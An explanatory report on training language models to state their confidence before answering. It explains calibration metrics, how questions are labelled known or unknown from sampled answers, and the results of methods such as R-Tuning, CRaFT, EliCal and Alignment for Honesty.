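# Training language models to state their confidence before they answer

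## What is a confidence prefix, and how is its calibration measured?

A confidence prefix is a phrase, number or special token at the start of a language model's reply that states how likely the model is to answer correctly. Language models sound as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right, which *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists among their dishonest behaviours. A prefix helps the reader decide whether to accept an answer or check it first.

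Researchers call any expression of confidence attached to an answer a "marker," and a confidence prefix is a marker that comes before the answer. Suppose three models are asked what year the Suez Canal opened. One replies "I'm certain: 1869," another "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869," and the third "I don't know." The first two replies differ only in their prefix, so a grader marks both correct. The third is a refusal and contains no answer.

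### How the prefix comes before the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. When the model writes the prefix "I'm certain", it has not yet written any of the answer. The prefix can also change the answer, because every later token depends on it. For example, a model might name one year after "I'm certain" and another after "I'm not sure, but".

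Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model to state its confidence before it answers. SFT trains the model further on example replies, making the tokens of each reply more probable.

The reply also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different answers. Greedy decoding hides how probable the prefix was, because a model that gives "certain" a probability of 51% writes the same word as a model that gives it 99%.

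Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that when a model writes "80%", it is unclear whether to trust the number or the probability with which the model wrote it. They instead read confidence directly from the model's probabilities. Their prompt asks the model whether it has enough information to answer, with A for "answer now" and S for "seek more". The confidence is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S.

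### The chance of answering correctly, and the chance that an answer is correct

A marker can describe two different quantities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as conditional probabilities:

- before the answer: P(correct | question)
- after the answer: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named two probabilities earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, and P(True) is the probability that one specific answer is correct. They worked with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

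A confidence prefix can only express P(correct | question). Suppose a model is sampled ten times on the Suez question and answers 1869 six times and 1859, the year digging began, four times. The right prefix for all ten replies is 0.6, because each prefix follows the same question and comes before the answer. A marker placed after the answer could be 0.9 for the replies that give 1869 and 0.1 for the others. If the model writes out its reasoning, the prefix comes before that too, so it is a forecast of how the whole attempt will turn out.

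The 0.6 in this example is the model's expected accuracy on the question. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the average correctness of all the replies the model could give, each weighted by its probability. Since nobody can list every possible reply, the paper estimates the average from 20 sampled answers per question. Expected accuracy depends on both the model and the question, because a question that one model always answers correctly may be too hard for another.

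Under greedy decoding, the model gives each question one fixed answer, which is either right or wrong, so a prefix of 0.6 can only be tested over many questions. About 60% of the answers with that prefix should be correct.

### Giving a word a number

A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" needs a number before it can be compared with a success rate. One way to get that number is to ask readers what probability the phrase conveys. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gives the median readings from one survey: 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "likely", 50% for "about even" and 20% for "unlikely". The spread of readings ranges from about 5 points for "about even" to 17.5 for "improbable". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews fifty years of such studies and notes that individual readers differ widely. The order of the phrases varies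 less than the numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions, and the group's numbers rose consistently as the wording became more confident.

Researchers can also define the scale themselves. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases, each with a numeric range, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains the model to use its phrases, and takes their ranges from a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases, so that the trained meanings start close to what readers expect.

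The remaining option is to base the number on the model's own accuracy. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a marker as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. If 80 of 100 replies with "I'm certain" are correct, "I'm certain" means 0.8 for that model on that set of questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) uses both kinds of number, one from a survey of 123 people and one from average accuracy on held-out questions. A number based on accuracy always matches the results on the questions used to calculate it, so it can only be tested on new questions. It can also differ from what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A reader who takes "certain" to mean 95% or more will trust this model too much, even though 0.8 is accurate.

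Without special training, models use these phrases inconsistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared the phrases with the models' internal confidence and found that the models had trouble distinguishing between them. The confidence level behind a given phrase also varied with the task and its difficulty, although the ranking of phrases stayed somewhat consistent.

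### Calibration and discrimination in one example

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence p, a share p is correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the confidence values match the model's accuracy. The made-up results below, in which the model answers all 100 questions, show how researchers measure each property.

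| Prefix | Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| unsure | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| doubtful | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the questions. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07.

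Three prefixes give obvious groups, but if the model states free numbers such as 0.83, a researcher has to divide the scale into bins. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that ECE is sensitive to bin width. As an extreme example, putting all 100 questions in the table into one bin gives an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.59. The ECE then falls to 0.03 because the "certain" and "doubtful" errors partly cancel. Ordinary choices can matter much less. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and changing the method of estimating ECE shifted the difference between the two by only 0.005 to 0.027.

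**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct "certain" answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The 50 "certain" answers add up to 8.5, the "unsure" ones to 7.5 and the "doubtful" ones to 3.4. Dividing the total of 19.4 by 100 questions gives a Brier score of 0.194. Lower scores are better, and a model whose stated confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25.

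**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The 59 correct and 41 wrong answers form 2,419 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,480 pairs and ties in 689, so AUROC is (1,480 + 344.5) / 2,419, or about 0.75.

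The three measures come apart once the numbers behind the prefixes change. Each row below uses the same 100 answers.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, as above | 0.07 | 0.194 | 0.75 |
| 0.59 for every question | 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.75 |
| 0.99, 0.98 or 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.393 | 0.75 |

A model that always states a confidence of 0.59 has a perfect ECE because 59% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. Finlay and colleagues give the same warning about any model that repeats its average accuracy. A low ECE is therefore little evidence by itself that a model's confidence is useful. A high AUROC, in turn, doesn't show that confidence matches accuracy. The model in the bottom row states near-certainty in every answer, but this doesn't lower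 its AUROC because the order of its confidence values is unchanged.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is a good summary of the two, but it doesn't show which one changed. Li, Shung and Stadie took Kimi K2.6's untrained confidence on a set of emergency-department cases and rescaled it to fit known success rates. The Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.124, while AUROC stayed at 0.686. The gain came entirely from better calibration, and the model's confidence was no better at separating the cases it got right from those it got wrong.

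Calibration can be very poor before training. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to state its confidence on math problems. It answered 13.79% of them correctly, with an ECE of 0.77. At that accuracy, an ECE that large means its typical stated confidence was around 0.9.

### Proper scoring rules

A penalty that trains or ranks models should not reward them for misreporting. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true probability, and a strictly proper one has its minimum there and nowhere else. Let q be the true chance of a correct answer and p the stated confidence. The expected Brier penalty is

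q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which falls steadily as p rises when q = 0.6, so a model would minimize it by stating p = 1 on a question it gets wrong 40% of the time. ECE is not strictly proper either, since the constant 0.59 minimizes it without matching the true probability for any single question. Cross-entropy, the standard loss in SFT, is strictly proper when it scores a model's prediction of whether an answer is correct.

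The expected Brier score of a prefix can't fall below the leftover term, q(1 − q). On the Suez question, where q = 0.6, even the ideal prefix has an expected score of 0.24. A marker placed after the answer would score 0.01 if it assigned 0.9 to 1869 and 0.1 to 1859. The two raw scores therefore measure forecasts made with different information.

### Why refusals are hard to score

All of these measures require an answer that can be graded, so they can't score a refusal. Suppose the model from the example refuses its 20 "doubtful" questions and changes nothing else. If a researcher drops the refusals, accuracy on the rest rises from 0.59 to 0.69 and ECE improves slightly, from 0.07 to 0.06. But the Brier score worsens to 0.20 and AUROC drops to 0.66, because the refused questions were the ones where low confidence had been most useful. Dropping them also removes four correct answers from the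 record. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence is even worse, because a model that refused every question would then get a perfect Brier score and a perfect ECE.

A refusal also prevents the reader from choosing how much risk of error to accept. With prefixes, a cautious reader of the same 100 answers could keep only the "certain" ones and get 80% accuracy on 50 questions, while a less cautious reader could also keep the "unsure" ones and get 69% accuracy on 80 questions.

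Researchers therefore tend to score refusals separately. Li, Yang and colleagues describe two common measures. The first is the refusal rate, which should be high on questions the model cannot answer and low on those it can. The second is the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions with the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. Both require deciding beforehand which questions count as unknown. Many benchmarks use the same list for every model, so a question listed as known may be unknown to the model being tested. The alternative is to sample a particular model's answers to each question and classify the question by how accurate they are.

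## How is a question classed as known, uncertain or unknown for a given model?

A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly almost every time, unknown if it almost never does, and uncertain if the result varies. Like expected accuracy, the classes depend on the model as well as the question. Ni and colleagues gave three small open models the same 14,267 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 21% of them correctly, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 27% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 32%. On at least 11% of the questions, therefore, the Llama model was right and the smaller Qwen model was wrong. Many labels made for one of these two models would be wrong for the other, so a developer needs to label the questions separately for each model.

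### From sampled answers to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample m answers to the question from the model, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Grade each answer against a reference answer, which researchers call the gold answer.
3. Divide the number of correct answers by m to estimate the model's expected accuracy on the question.
4. Compare the estimate with two thresholds to choose the class.

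With m = 10, a developer might call a question known if all ten answers are correct, unknown if none are, and uncertain otherwise. The Suez question, with six correct answers out of ten, would be uncertain.

Each step involves choices that can change the label. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, sampled ten answers per question and counted only exact matches with the gold answer. Exact matching takes little compute, but it can reject "Lesseps" when the gold answer is "Ferdinand de Lesseps". Ni and colleagues instead had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judge whether each answer was correct. The prompt can also change the label, because a model can do better with solved examples than without. Zhu and colleagues showed the model three solved examples before each question when they made the labels, but none when they tested the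 trained model, so the labels may overstate how well the model can answer some questions without examples.

Multiple-choice questions need different thresholds, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. The chance that ten such guesses are all wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the rule above would call most pure guesses "uncertain". For these questions, Zhu and colleagues read the probability of the correct option directly from the model instead of sampling answers. That removes sampling noise, but the correct option still has a probability of 0.25 rather than zero when the model is purely guessing.

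Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a finer scheme in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-M each question with ten different sets of solved examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
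| HighlyKnown | always correct | not considered |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | not considered |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct |

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown divide what a three-class scheme would call uncertain. The division is useful because many applications use greedy decoding. On a WeaklyKnown question, the model can produce the right answer when sampled, but its greedy answer is always wrong. The prefix "I'm not sure, but" would suit the sampled answers but overstate the chance that the greedy one is correct.

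### How often ten samples give the wrong label

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of expected accuracy. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from m answers is √(p(1 − p)/m), or about 0.14 for p = 0.3 and m = 10. A question the model answers correctly 30% of the time will often appear to have a rate of 20% or 40%, and sometimes 10% or 50%.

The table shows how likely different results are when the true rate is known and the ten answers are independent.

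| True success rate | 0 of 10 correct | 4 to 6 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 1% | 35% |

Suppose a question is labelled "unknown" when all ten sampled answers are wrong. A question the model answers correctly 10% of the time then has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of getting that label, while one it answers correctly 30% of the time has about a 3% chance. The first error is fairly harmless, because a model that is right one time in ten should express low confidence anyway. Reducing its probability below 5% would take 29 samples per question.

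Sampling error causes much more mislabeling when the "uncertain" class is narrow. If the class covers only estimates from 0.4 to 0.6, a third of the questions with a true rate of 50% fall outside it, and a third of those with a true rate of 30% fall inside. In a training set with 100 questions at 50% and 200 at 30%, the class would contain about 66 of the first group and 68 of the second, so about half of its members would not belong there. Doubling the samples to 20 helps only moderately. About 74% of the questions at 50% would get the right label, and 23% of those at 30% would still be labeled "uncertain".

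A wide class, such as one to nine correct answers out of ten, avoids most of these errors but puts questions with very different success rates under the same phrase. Another option is to train on the estimate itself, without classes. The estimate may be 0.4 for a question whose true rate is 0.3, but such errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and they tend to cancel when the model learns from many similar questions. A loss can also use the estimate to weight each training example.

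### Labels with few or no gold answers

Grading requires a gold answer for every question, which is expensive in specialist fields, so some researchers use signals from the model itself. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoKE, which needs one greedy answer per question and no grading. It takes the lowest probability among the answer's tokens as the model's confidence, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.35 gets 0.35.

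Chen and colleagues ranked the training questions of the trivia dataset TriviaQA by this confidence. They labelled the bottom 10% unknown and the top 20% known, and left out the other 70%. They then trained Llama2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to answer the known questions and admit ignorance on the unknown ones. For comparison, they trained the same models with labels based on gold answers. The score below is the average of the percentage of known questions that the model still answers correctly and the percentage of unknown questions on which it admits ignorance or answers correctly.

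| Model and labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, gold answers | 79.4 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| 7B, CoKE | 75.0 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| 13B, gold answers | 82.0 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| 13B, CoKE | 73.3 | 69.2 | 76.4 |

Labels based on gold answers worked better on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. On the two datasets not used in training, CoKE did better in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. CoKE differs in more than its labels, because it also trains the model to respond consistently to different prompts about the same question. Without this consistency training, the 7B model's scores on those two datasets fell to 69.2 and 74.8, still higher than with gold-answer labels.

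Token probabilities can't reveal a model's confident mistakes. If a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, with a probability near 1, CoKE labels the question known and trains the model to keep its wrong answer.

Agreement among sampled answers has the same weakness. Ni and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that meant the same as its greedy answer. On TriviaQA, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC was only 0.55, barely better than chance. A model that makes the same reasoning error every time would produce this result.

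Their method, EliCal, therefore trains the model first to predict agreement on about 568,000 questions, then to predict expected accuracy, measured against gold answers, on just 1,000 of them. The questions come from HonestyBench, a collection of ten question sets they built for EliCal, which also includes about 71,000 test questions. Each question comes with one greedy and 20 sampled answers from each of the three models named above, graded for both agreement and correctness. The model still predicts before it answers, but an added output layer gives the prediction as a number, so the model doesn't write a prefix.

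For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average results on test questions from the five sets used in training were:

| Training labels | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| About 560,000 correctness labels | 0.86 | not listed |

The combination came close to full labelling while using under 0.2% of the correctness labels. On five sets that the model had not trained on, AUROC was also 0.84, against 0.77 for the 1,000 correctness labels alone. The gain was smaller for Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose AUROC on the familiar sets rose from 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.83 for full labelling. The familiar-set results may be slightly too high for every trained method, because Ni and colleagues used those test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

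The same experiments support the idea that noise in the estimates cancels out. When Ni and colleagues reduced the samples behind each agreement score from 20 to two, the average AUROC of the raw scores fell from 0.74 to 0.68. But for a model trained on those scores, AUROC fell by only about 0.005 and still rounded to 0.71, and the full method stayed at 0.84. They varied only the agreement labels, so the result doesn't establish that two samples would be enough for the correctness labels.

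### Leaving out borderline questions

Borderline questions can give a model conflicting training signals even when every answer is graded correctly. Zhu and colleagues use the term "static conflict" for one form of this, in which two questions produce nearly the same hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a question) but have opposite labels, so the model is trained to answer one and refuse the other. They found many such pairs. To reduce these conflicts, they add a second measure, certainty, which for short-answer questions is the average similarity among the ten sampled answers. They keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. This separates the two groups more cleanly, but it leaves out questions to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, where a warning would be especially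 useful.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the hidden states to choose the questions. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and record which it answers correctly.
2. Train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state x whether the answer will be correct. It learns weights w and an offset b, and the boundary between its two predictions is where w·x + b = 0.
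3. For each remaining training question, calculate the distance from the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.
4. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, and label each one known or unknown according to its side.

The distance is a reasonable guide to label quality. When An and colleagues sorted questions into ten groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6. They then trained Qwen3-8B on different selections of questions. Their reliability score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers known questions and how well it refuses unknown ones.

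| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle 25% | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest 25% | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Ten sampled answers all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| No filtering, one answer per question | 75.0 | 58.7 |

Keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers achieved a little under half of the probe's gain, without access to hidden states. The probe's advantage also depended on reading the hidden state at the last token of the question, as in the results above. When An and colleagues read it after the model's answer instead, the TriviaQA score was 75.6, slightly below the simpler filter's. Stricter selection, keeping only the farthest 6.25%, left too little training data and reduced the score to 68.1.

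These filters suit a model that must either answer or refuse. A model with an "I'm not sure, but" prefix also needs training examples from the middle range, and many of the questions GeoDe removes as noise may be ones the model answers correctly about half the time. A developer who wants a three-way prefix could sample more answers to the questions near each threshold instead of removing them.

### Why labels go out of date

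Developers usually label the questions once, before training, but training changes what the model can answer. Some questions become easier as the model learns to use knowledge it already had, while others become harder. Dang, Hu and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuning on new facts causes errors about facts the model knew before (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues link these errors to the loss of existing knowledge during training (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*).

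Zhu and colleagues call the first kind of change a dynamic conflict, because the model can now answer a question but the target answer in its training example is still "I don't know". To find these questions in advance, they use what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly with near certainty, then measure its accuracy on the whole training set again. They remove the questions on which accuracy started below the threshold and then rose.

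The size of the problem varied between question sets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the figure was only 12% to 23%, depending on how many questions the rehearsal used. These percentages may overstate how much the model learned, because they include any increase, however small, and on TriviaQA a second set of ten samples can give a higher score by luck. On MMLU, only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. Rising low scores and falling high ones could mean that the model's probabilities had simply become less extreme.

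The full method, CRaFT, combines the rehearsal filter with the certainty measure. Zhu and colleagues score it by taking the percentage of correct answers and subtracting a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty is the percentage of wrong answers multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. A model that merely refuses questions at random therefore scores zero. The results for Llama3-8B-Instruct were:

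| Questions and labels | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy only | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA, accuracy only | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA, CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, where a model refuses questions it could have answered. But across two Llama models and four question sets, training with CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than training on labels based on accuracy alone in seven of eight comparisons. CRaFT's higher scores came mostly from fewer wrong answers. On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.4 with CRaFT, while the untrained model scored 5.0 when simply told to admit ignorance.

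The rehearsal filter helped in some cases. Removing it lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's TriviaQA score from 21.5 to 12.8, but slightly raised Llama2-7B-Chat's MMLU score, from 12.5 to 13.0. Another way to deal with outdated labels is to grade new answers during training, which requires more sampling.

### Questions about things that do not exist

A question about something that does not exist is unknown to every model and remains so during training, so it can be labelled without sampling. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set, HypoTermInstruct, around invented terms. They checked 909 candidate terms against three search engines and a large text collection, and kept 676. Many of the questions pair an invented term with a real one, and the target answer explains the real term and says that the other does not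 appear to exist. Other questions contain only real terms, so that the model doesn't learn to deny that every term exists.

To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B, each in a base version and a version already trained to follow instructions. They ran 400 pairs of training runs with identical settings and the same number of examples. In one run of each pair, questions from HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13% of the general training data. The table gives the median change in percentage points.

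| Model | Invented-term test | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The invented-term test uses new terms but the same style of question as the training data, so the large Gemma gains could partly reflect practice with the format. FactScore, which checks the factual claims in a model's writing about real subjects, is a better test of whether the caution carries over. Scores improved for all four models, but by less than one point. Explicit refusals on real terms rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but the models also ignored the terms less often, so they gave substantive answers slightly more often overall.

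Invented terms provide examples of only the lowest confidence level. They don't show which real questions a model answers correctly 40% or 90% of the time, so labels for the other confidence prefixes still have to come from the model's own answers.

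## What is the model trained to write for each class of question?

Once the questions have labels, a developer writes a target reply for each one, and the model learns to reproduce it. The developer has to decide how to word the confidence marker and what to put after it. For example, the reply could follow "I'm not sure, but" with the correct answer, the model's own guess, or a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true.

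### Choosing the marker outside the model

In an early system, a separate network determined how confident the reply should sound, and the language model only supplied the wording. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) built it around BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and described it in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its replies.

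The system works in four steps:

1. BlenderBot writes a reply in the usual way.
2. A calibrator, a small network trained on 50,000 of BlenderBot's replies, reads the chatbot's hidden states and estimates the probability that the reply is correct.
3. The software converts this probability into a control token: DK for "don't know", LO for low confidence or HI for high confidence.
4. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot takes the question, the first reply and the control token as input, and writes a new reply with that level of confidence.

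For example, BlenderBot wrote that a garron (a small horse) "is a type of lizard". The full system wrote, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

Mielke and colleagues used 1,000 questions to find the cutoffs that made confident replies most accurate. The cutoffs were a probability of 0.375 for HI and zero for DK, so the system never selected DK. On 3,793 other questions, the share of confident replies that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, which is still far below what most readers would expect of an answer that sounds certain. The number of confident replies also fell from 1,062 to 72, so the number of correct ones fell from about 145 to about 28.

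In the same work, a calibrator that used only the question predicted correctness almost as well as one that also used the reply, with an average cross-entropy of 0.180 instead of 0.165. So most of the useful information was available before the answer, as a confidence prefix requires. The confidence wording could also change the answer. An earlier version of the rewriting model received the control token but not BlenderBot's first reply. Of the questions that BlenderBot had answered correctly, this version answered only 57% correctly with the HI token, compared with 88% for the final version.

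The control token was part of the input, so the chatbot did not choose the marker itself. Mielke and colleagues suggested that researchers could in future train a model to express the right level of confidence directly.

### Early training with the marker after the answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write its own confidence marker. Each training example contained an arithmetic question, GPT-3's answer and then a confidence level, either a percentage or one of five words such as "lowest" or "medium". The answers could be wrong because the aim was to describe GPT-3's accuracy, not improve it.

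The confidence level for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, estimated from 100 examples. This can give an easy question the wrong label. For instance, "10 × 10" might get a low confidence level because GPT-3 gets most multiplications of two-digit numbers wrong.

After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220 on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, compared with 0.341 for stating the same confidence on every question. On multiplication and division, the two scores were 0.155 and 0.153, so the model's stated confidence was of little use there.

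In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used only two markers. They compared one answer from the model with the gold answer, and labelled the question certain if the two matched and uncertain if they didn't. The target reply was the gold answer followed by "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. If a model answered 1859 to the Suez question, its target would be "1869. I am unsure."

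In this training data, both markers always follow a correct answer, so there are no examples of a wrong answer followed by "I am unsure". The model has to learn which marker to write from the question, or from the probability it assigns to the gold answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on two datasets, with both familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. They measured average precision, which is high when the correct answers have the highest confidence. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the gold answers, in ten of twelve comparisons, but six of those gains were under one point. The three largest gains, of 10 to 17 points, all came from LLaMA-13B. In two of those three cases, the ordinary fine-tuned 13B model scored lower than the 7B one, so an unusually weak baseline may explain part of the gain.

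### Four target replies for one question

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) moved the marker to the start of the reply. They sampled ten answers from LLaMA2-Chat-13B for each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions to estimate its expected accuracy on each question. Most of their methods count a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct, so their "known" class includes many questions that this report calls uncertain.

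The four methods compared differ in their target replies. In one example, the model had to name a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. It answered "Gimli" in three of ten samples, so its expected accuracy was 0.3.

| Method | Target for the dwarf question |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Gimli, with no marker |
| Confidence-Num | "I'm only about 30% confident to answer the question correctly, but", then Gimli |
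| Confidence-Verb | "I'm not completely sure about this, but", then Gimli |
| Multisample | Gimli in three training examples, a refusal in the other seven |

If none of the ten answers is correct, all four methods train the model to refuse. Confidence-Verb has five phrases for the other questions:

- "I'm really not sure about this, but"
- "I'm not completely sure about this, but"
- "I don't have strong feelings either way, but"
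- "I'm fairly confident that"
- "I'm absolutely certain that"

Some of these phrases match the model's accuracy poorly. A reader who sees "I'm not completely sure about this" will probably expect the answer to be right more often than not, but the model's answers after this phrase are right 30% of the time. "I don't have strong feelings either way" sounds like a lack of preference and gives little indication of how likely the answer is to be correct.

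### How the four methods were scored

Yang and colleagues compare each trained model with the original model on the same questions, using three scores:

- **Prudence** covers the questions that the original model did not answer correctly and the trained model still doesn't. It is the share of these that the trained model refuses.
- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the trained model refuses.
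- **Honesty** is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness, with all scores as percentages.

A model that never refuses has prudence and over-conservativeness scores of 0, so its honesty score is 50. A model that refuses everything also scores 50. Accuracy is measured separately. A reply counts as accurate if it contains the correct answer, even if it also contains typical refusal wording.

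The table shows results for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA and on Non-AmbigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions that the researchers did not use for training. "Prompt only" is the untrained model with an instruction that allows it to refuse. "Gold answers" is a model trained on the same questions as Absolute, but with the gold answer in place of each refusal.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy | Non-AmbigQA honesty | Non-AmbigQA accuracy |
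|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 | 50.06 | 49.63 |
| Prompt only | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 | 57.39 | 46.91 |
| Gold answers | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 71.47 | 50.11 | 45.16 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 | 60.59 | 47.51 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 69.80 | 67.54 | 47.02 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 | 68.74 | 49.54 |
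| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 | 70.18 | 44.26 |

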